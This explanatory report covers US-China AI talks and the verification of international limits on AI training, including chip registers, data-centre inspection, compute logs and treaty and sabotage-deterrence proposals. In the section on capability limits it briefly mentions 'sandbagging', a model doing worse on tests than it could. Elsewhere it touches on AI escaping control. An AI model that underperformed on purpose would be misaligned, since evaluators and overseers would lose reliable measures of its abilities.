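The same day, Trump and Xi signed a declaration with Vladimir Putin. The three leaders repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists the declaration's other subjects as fuel supplies, UN reform and international courts. The declaration does not seem to mention AI, though it would have been a natural place to bring Russia into the Lima statement on human control.

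There is no public record of a separate session of the AI Dialogue in November. In October Mao would not say when the dialogue would meet or whether senior officials would attend, and told a reporter to ask the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the leaders' very short conversation as the exchange they had promised. Trump and Xi should get another chance to discuss AI at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

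### What the agreements amount to

The results fall into four groups, from the easiest to agree on to the hardest.

| Kind of result | What exists | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Shared language | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024); humans in military decisions (2026) | Both governments published the first; only American officials have described the second |
| Communication | The AI Dialogue, the incident channel and a planned memorandum between the armed forces | Officials held a first exchange in September; the channel has no public procedures |
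| Exchange of practice | None known | Bessent has proposed sharing testing methods |
| Limit on behaviour | None | Neither government has publicly offered one |

No agreement so far falls into the last two groups. The Lima statement comes closest to a limit, since it describes something neither country should do. But it belongs with shared language because the leaders affirmed a principle without promising any specific change to how their armed forces work. A real limit might forbid AI attacks on hospitals and power grids, or training runs above a certain size. Such a promise would need a way to verify it, which the two governments have not publicly discussed.

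### Summits, the UN and the Paris Call

Wider forums have also produced mostly joint statements. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. But at the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement, which was mostly about inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States refused to.

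In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing would like to base in Shanghai. It would promote cooperation on rules and help poorer countries use AI. The plan fits China's aim of selling its models abroad. Kratsios's remarks suggest that Washington would not join.

The newest effort, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, includes companies as well as governments. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web, they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call could still help with one problem in the bilateral channel, which is that companies usually find out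 about an incident before governments do.

On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for a global framework within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. This is less achievable than Beijing's support for a central UN role makes it sound. A framework without the United States would leave out the companies with the most capable models.

### Do talks lead to limits?

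Supporters of the talks think governments have to start with something easy. The summit in September brought no major breakthrough, but analysts told CBS News that working groups could keep disputes from escalating (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that quick results in a simpler field such as farm trade could build trust between the two governments. The Cold War offers some support for starting small. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, and less than two months later they agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests. But both agreements came after the Cuban missile crisis frightened the two leaders, so the hotline may have had little to do with the treaty.

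The trust game gives a reason to doubt that statements alone build much trust. As the economist Robert Aumann pointed out about such games in 1990, even a country that intends to race does better if its rival holds back, so it will promise restraint whether or not it means it. The other government therefore can't learn from the promise whether the country intends to race.

Actions that would set back a country planning to race are more informative about a government's intentions. For example, sharing a good test for deception would help a rival build a safer model, and reporting an embarrassing accident would expose a company's weakness. If Washington had used the channel to tell Beijing about the Hugging Face attack before the press found out, Chinese officials would have learned more about American intentions than they did from any of the year's summits.

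Critics worry that talks take the place of limits, since leaders can point to a dialogue and do nothing else. There is little sign of this so far, because Trump did not want new guardrails and no proposal for a joint limit was under discussion. It could still happen, especially if Congress or the companies began to press for an agreement and the White House could answer that one was already being discussed.

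The talks may still prevent a misunderstanding between the two countries, which would justify holding them, but they do much less about the race itself. On CNBC, Bessent said the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The interview gave Chinese officials no reason to expect the United States to slow down.

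## How limits on advanced AI could be checked and enforced

Neither the United States nor China can check whether the other is keeping to a limit on AI training. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, found that nobody could yet verify rules for computing in data centres, but that five years of serious work would probably make it possible. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which companies can train a model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, and a treaty has to cover even the secret work of armies and spy agencies. The five years would end in 2030 if the work had begun when they published, but neither government is known to have started on that scale.

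### What an agreement could limit

| Limit | How a rival could observe it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute: the number of operations in a training run | Records from data centres | Better algorithms achieve more with the same number |
| Data centres: how many chips a site or country may have | Chip registers, satellites, electricity use, inspections | The same chips can serve customers or train models |
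| Capabilities: what a model may be able to do | Tests of the model | A developer can hide its best model |
| AI doing AI research: how much compute may go to it | Records that sort each job by purpose | Research is hard to tell apart from other work |

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Limits on AI would face a similar problem, because data centres are the easiest part of AI to see from outside, but the most worrying activities happen inside them.

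A limit on capabilities would address the danger most directly, but a model may do worse on a test than it could. Harack and colleagues list this problem, called "sandbagging", among those still open. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a simpler measure called loss, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text after the first stage of training. Stronger models have lower loss. Under his proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

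Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but thought that loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a company could respect the limit while its models kept getting better at dangerous tasks. A foreign government would also have to know that the figures were for the company's best model.

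A limit on AI research has to define which work counts as research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count too much work as capabilities research than too little. They note that counting everything an AI company does would be simpler and harder to evade, but would also stop the company from using its spare compute to improve safety.

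### Registering chips

Most proposals begin with chips. The main reason, given in the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), is that nobody can build frontier AI without a lot of compute. Chips are also physical objects made in very few factories.

Factories would record each chip's serial number in a register, and owners would then report every sale or change of location. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also suggests inspecting the factories to find out how many chips they really make.

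Inspectors could visit a chip to confirm it is where its owner says. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, such visits could begin immediately, and the high-tech alternative is chips that prove their own location. One way is to send the chip a coded message and time the reply. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres from the sender.

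A register would catch a company that bought 50,000 chips and declared 30,000. It would miss smuggled chips, chips from a secret factory and, at first, all the chips companies already own. The most detailed draft treaty is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Under the treaty, police and intelligence agencies would track down the existing chips. New chips will soon outnumber the old ones, but the danger depends on how many chips are outside the system, not their share of the total.

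The middle estimate is that 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. If all of them were as powerful as Nvidia's H100, they could carry out four training runs of 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) at once, each in about three months. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ operations as its threshold for a frontier model.

### Finding and inspecting data centres

Satellites can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment and power lines, and heat images can show whether it is running. Whether anyone notices the data centre depends on its size. The table assumes that a training run lasts 90 days, that H100 chips work at 40 per cent of their top speed, and that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

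| Size of the training run | H100s needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

A 45-megawatt site is hard to hide from a government that is looking for it. But a developer could put chips that use half a megawatt, about as much power as two supermarkets, in an ordinary office building.

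MIRI's draft would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuous physical access until engineers had developed chips that could report on their own use. Inspections this intrusive have a precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors spent 13 years stationed at the gates of one missile factory in each other's country.

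Inspecting only the sites that a country declares is not enough. In the 1980s international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities, including a research complex where Iraq was also doing secret work in other buildings. They discovered the extent of Iraq's secret programme only after it lost the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites, but only in countries that accept those powers.

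MIRI's draft allows "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, but a council that includes the United States and China would have to approve them by consensus, so each country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it. Even so, no member asked for one in the convention's first 25 years.

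The largest sites are the easiest to find, but their size makes it harder to check what they are doing. Inspectors could count every chip at a site without learning what runs the chips had done. A one-gigawatt campus could power about 700,000 H100s, and 0.4 per cent of them could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, the most that MIRI would allow, in ten days.

### Records of what the chips do

Inspectors therefore need records of each computing job. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a system in four steps:

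- The company logs every job, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long, and what code or data it ran on.
- AI systems and people sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else.
- The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks.
- An outside auditor checks the logs and the sorting.

In their example, capabilities research takes up 66 per cent of a company's compute without a limit and 20 per cent with one. They argue that a basic audit would be too easy to cheat, but that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reported 20 per cent could be using 26, which would still slow its capabilities research considerably. The bigger problems are that a company could leave computers out of the log or describe capabilities research as something else.

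The same audit could not enforce a ban on large training runs. On a one-gigawatt campus, 6 per cent of the chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* likewise argues that checking totals, such as a model's training compute or the share of compute used for training, would not be enough. Inspectors would have to examine individual jobs.

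Companies and armies will not want foreigners to read their logs. Harack and colleagues propose installing simple, specialised hardware in each data centre to verify what the chips do. A separate data centre, which both countries had inspected and trusted, would then check the results without revealing the secrets in them. They expect verification to take years, mainly because of this equipment. They think verification could work for data centres but is much less likely to work for weapons that carry their own AI, because no army will let a rival examine the software in its drones.

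### What insiders could reveal

Whistleblowers can reveal things that satellites and logs miss, such as a hidden site or the real purpose of a project. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that a country can secretly break a treaty that has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. After an anthrax leak killed at least 66 people in 1979, the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, more than a decade after the treaty was signed, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of the programme's scientists, defected to Britain.

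Relying on whistleblowers to expose violations would also favour China. American employees have signed open letters against their own companies' plans, and US state law protects some who report dangers. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret laboratory would risk a long prison sentence. Whistleblowing will probably become less useful in both countries as AI does more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer people.

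### Fixed limits and better algorithms

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had usually estimated more. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs therefore misses many of the models it was meant to cover. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, this threshold left the Hugging Face attack outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, although McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other companies.

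Even a well-chosen threshold soon becomes out of date. MIRI uses an older estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the gain at about sixfold. To keep stopping models of the same strength, a threshold that starts at L would have to fall to L/6ᵗ after t years:

| Years from now | Threshold if efficiency triples each year | Threshold if it improves sixfold each year |
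|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |

At the sixfold rate, the threshold must fall by 14 per cent a month, halving about every four and a half months. The cut from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ that Anthropic recommends would make up for only 15 months of progress. After five years the threshold would cover jobs that 16 H100s could finish in under a month, including a lot of ordinary university research.

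The limit on unmonitored chips has the same problem. Today 16 H100s would need about 500 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. After four years of sixfold annual progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in less than five months. To give the same protection, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to fewer than three after one year and to less than one after two.

This may be too pessimistic. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so a hidden cluster might not get the full benefit. An agreement that successfully restricted research would also slow the improvements. But progress is uneven. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current models, saved about two years of ordinary progress by itself.

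Users of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is often discussed, soon argued about Kaplan's figures. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called them "really bad news" for agreements that depend on counting compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models could easily exclude Anthropic's strongest ones, which may have needed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Nesov's figure is a guess, but it matters whether the strongest models are excluded, because an agreement needs to cover the most dangerous models and could leave out weaker ones. Kaplan's disclosure is also less of a problem for MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴, which a Claude model would exceed even if it had used only a fiftieth of California's threshold.

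### Three proposals

Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 show how much plans for an agreement differ. In January 2026 the research group Forethought published the philosopher William MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, an early sketch that he does not plan to develop. In July AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, whose "Plan A" is a detailed story about how the world could reach superintelligence safely. The group recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen.

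| | MIRI's draft | MacAskill's convention | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Bans training above 10²⁴ operations and research that leads towards superintelligence, possibly for decades | Pauses frontier AI for a month while governments draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and other matters | Delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public |
| Parties | The United States and China lead, and countries that stay out can't have AI chips | The United States invites countries that verifiably pause too | The United States and China make a deal in 2029, and dozens of companies worldwide catch up with the leaders |
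| Penalties | Diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then action to disrupt the violator's project | Exclusion from the convention | "Mutually assured compute destruction" |

MIRI's threshold is strict enough to prohibit training another model like DeepSeek's R1 in the same way, since R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

MacAskill's plan requires much less. The United States would promise in advance to pause when a panel of experts decided that an intelligence explosion was beginning, and would then call the convention. With an average lead of seven months over China, it could lose one month and still be ahead. But a month is very little time to write treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed START, their 1991 nuclear arms treaty. MacAskill expects governments to do most of the work beforehand.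 China would also have to prove that it had paused, which it could not do with today's tools.

MIRI would stop research on better algorithms, while the AI Futures Project's Plan A would publish it so that no country could surprise the others. Publishing is safe only if inspectors monitor nearly all the chips that could put a new algorithm to dangerous use. One reply to backslashN pointed out that if frontier models need less compute than Plan A assumes, a secret project is easier to hide and the slowdown can't last as long. MIRI's ban would also be hard to enforce, because researchers can work on algorithms with few chips.

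Any of these plans could fail over who concedes first, as the Baruch Plan did. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, and that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, because otherwise it would have to accept inspections while only the United States had the bomb. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

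An AI agreement would similarly require China to stop while it was behind. Beijing would probably want access to chips or chipmaking machines in return, and Washington would want inspectors in Chinese data centres before it gave anything up. MIRI recommends starting with small steps to build confidence. If the two countries are in a trust game, each step only needs to show each side that the other is keeping its word.

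Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think traditional arms control suits AI badly. Military and civilian AI are often the same, so inspectors would have to see both military and commercial secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies that would set standards, such as watermarks or special hardware, to make military systems recognisable. Companies would join to keep access to rich markets and government contracts. The cartel could reduce the risk of misunderstandings between armies but would not slow a race to superintelligence.

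### Deterrence by sabotage

If the two countries can't agree on limits, they might restrain each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country that tried to dominate the world with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The rivals could begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack power supplies, and as a last resort bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that fear of such attacks already restrains both countries, and that governments should make the threat clearer and build data centres away from cities.

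The comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading in one important way, because this plan requires a country to attack first, based on what it thinks a rival is about to achieve. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it doesn't have to act as long as deterrence works.

That makes the red line very important, but it is hard to tell where it would be. AI improves gradually, and a company can switch a data centre from serving customers to research without changing anything a satellite could see. For example, a government might put the loss from a rival's superintelligence at 100 and the loss from a war at 300, and expect an attack to have a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 10 per cent chance of starting a war. It would then gain by attacking only if it thought the project would otherwise have more than a 60 per cent chance of success, and the project may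 be finished by the time the government is that sure.

A country that expects sabotage can also hide its data centres, put them underground or spread the work over many sites. Copies of a model can survive the destruction of the data centre where it was trained. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, and Iraq's nuclear programme became larger and more secret. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges, yet Iran was soon enriching more uranium than before. Sabotage might delay an AI project by months, which could matter in a close race, but the victim would probably rebuild with better protection.

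The most serious objection to sabotage is that both countries have nuclear weapons. An American attack on a Chinese data centre would be an attack on Chinese territory, and the building might also run software for hospitals and banks. Hidden cyberattacks are also risky, though they look safer. Rendall and colleagues point out that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems had already been compromised. The United States has more to lose from sabotage because its compute is concentrated in a few companies' enormous sites, while dozens of Chinese developers share a smaller supply.

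Karl Mueller of RAND asks how a country could avoid becoming the target of a preventive attack. It could protect and conceal its AI facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival by being open about the project or sharing technology. Threatening retaliation does little to deter attacks that nobody can trace. Concealment conflicts with reassurance, because the rival fears a hidden data centre most. Concealment would also defeat most of the verification methods described above.

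In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Mueller later proposed a strategy that depends less on the rival's choices. The United States would ensure it could survive a rival's breakthrough by making its own AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

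A country can begin this strategy without a treaty or inspectors. If it works, coming second becomes less frightening, which reduces the reward for racing and the temptation to attack. However, it does little about the risk of losing control of AI. More secure computer networks would help against an AI system that had escaped, but the strategy doesn't limit how fast companies build more capable systems.

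### How committed money affects an agreement

The five largest American spenders have signed contracts worth more than $3 trillion, mostly on the assumption that AI will keep improving. A strict limit would hurt Nvidia and other suppliers most, because customers would order fewer new chips. It would also hurt AI developers whose share prices depend on rapid growth. MIRI acknowledges that its proposed agreement would be costly for industry and financial markets.

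Cloud companies might object less if they could keep selling access to existing models. In Dean and Larsen's example, limiting research raises the share of compute that serves customers from about a fifth to 51 per cent. But developers would all have to find buyers for more than twice as much compute at the same time, with models that were no longer improving much. Prices would probably fall, and Anthropic would still owe rent on its leases.

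Governments could pay some of these costs to win support for a limit. If the five companies' future leases ran for 15 to 20 years and a limit left half the buildings empty, rent on the empty half would be roughly $33 billion to $44 billion a year, which Washington could afford. Compensation for cancelled chip orders would cost much more. Every new contract adds to these costs and to the number of suppliers, lenders and shareholders who would lobby against a limit.

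The same investment has made some of the checking easier by concentrating ownership of AI chips. Five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, so inspectors could cover most of it by dealing with those companies and a limited number of very large sites. This advantage will fade if algorithms keep improving. At the sixfold yearly rate, a model that now takes a 45-megawatt site to train would need less than eight megawatts in a year and little more than one megawatt in two years.
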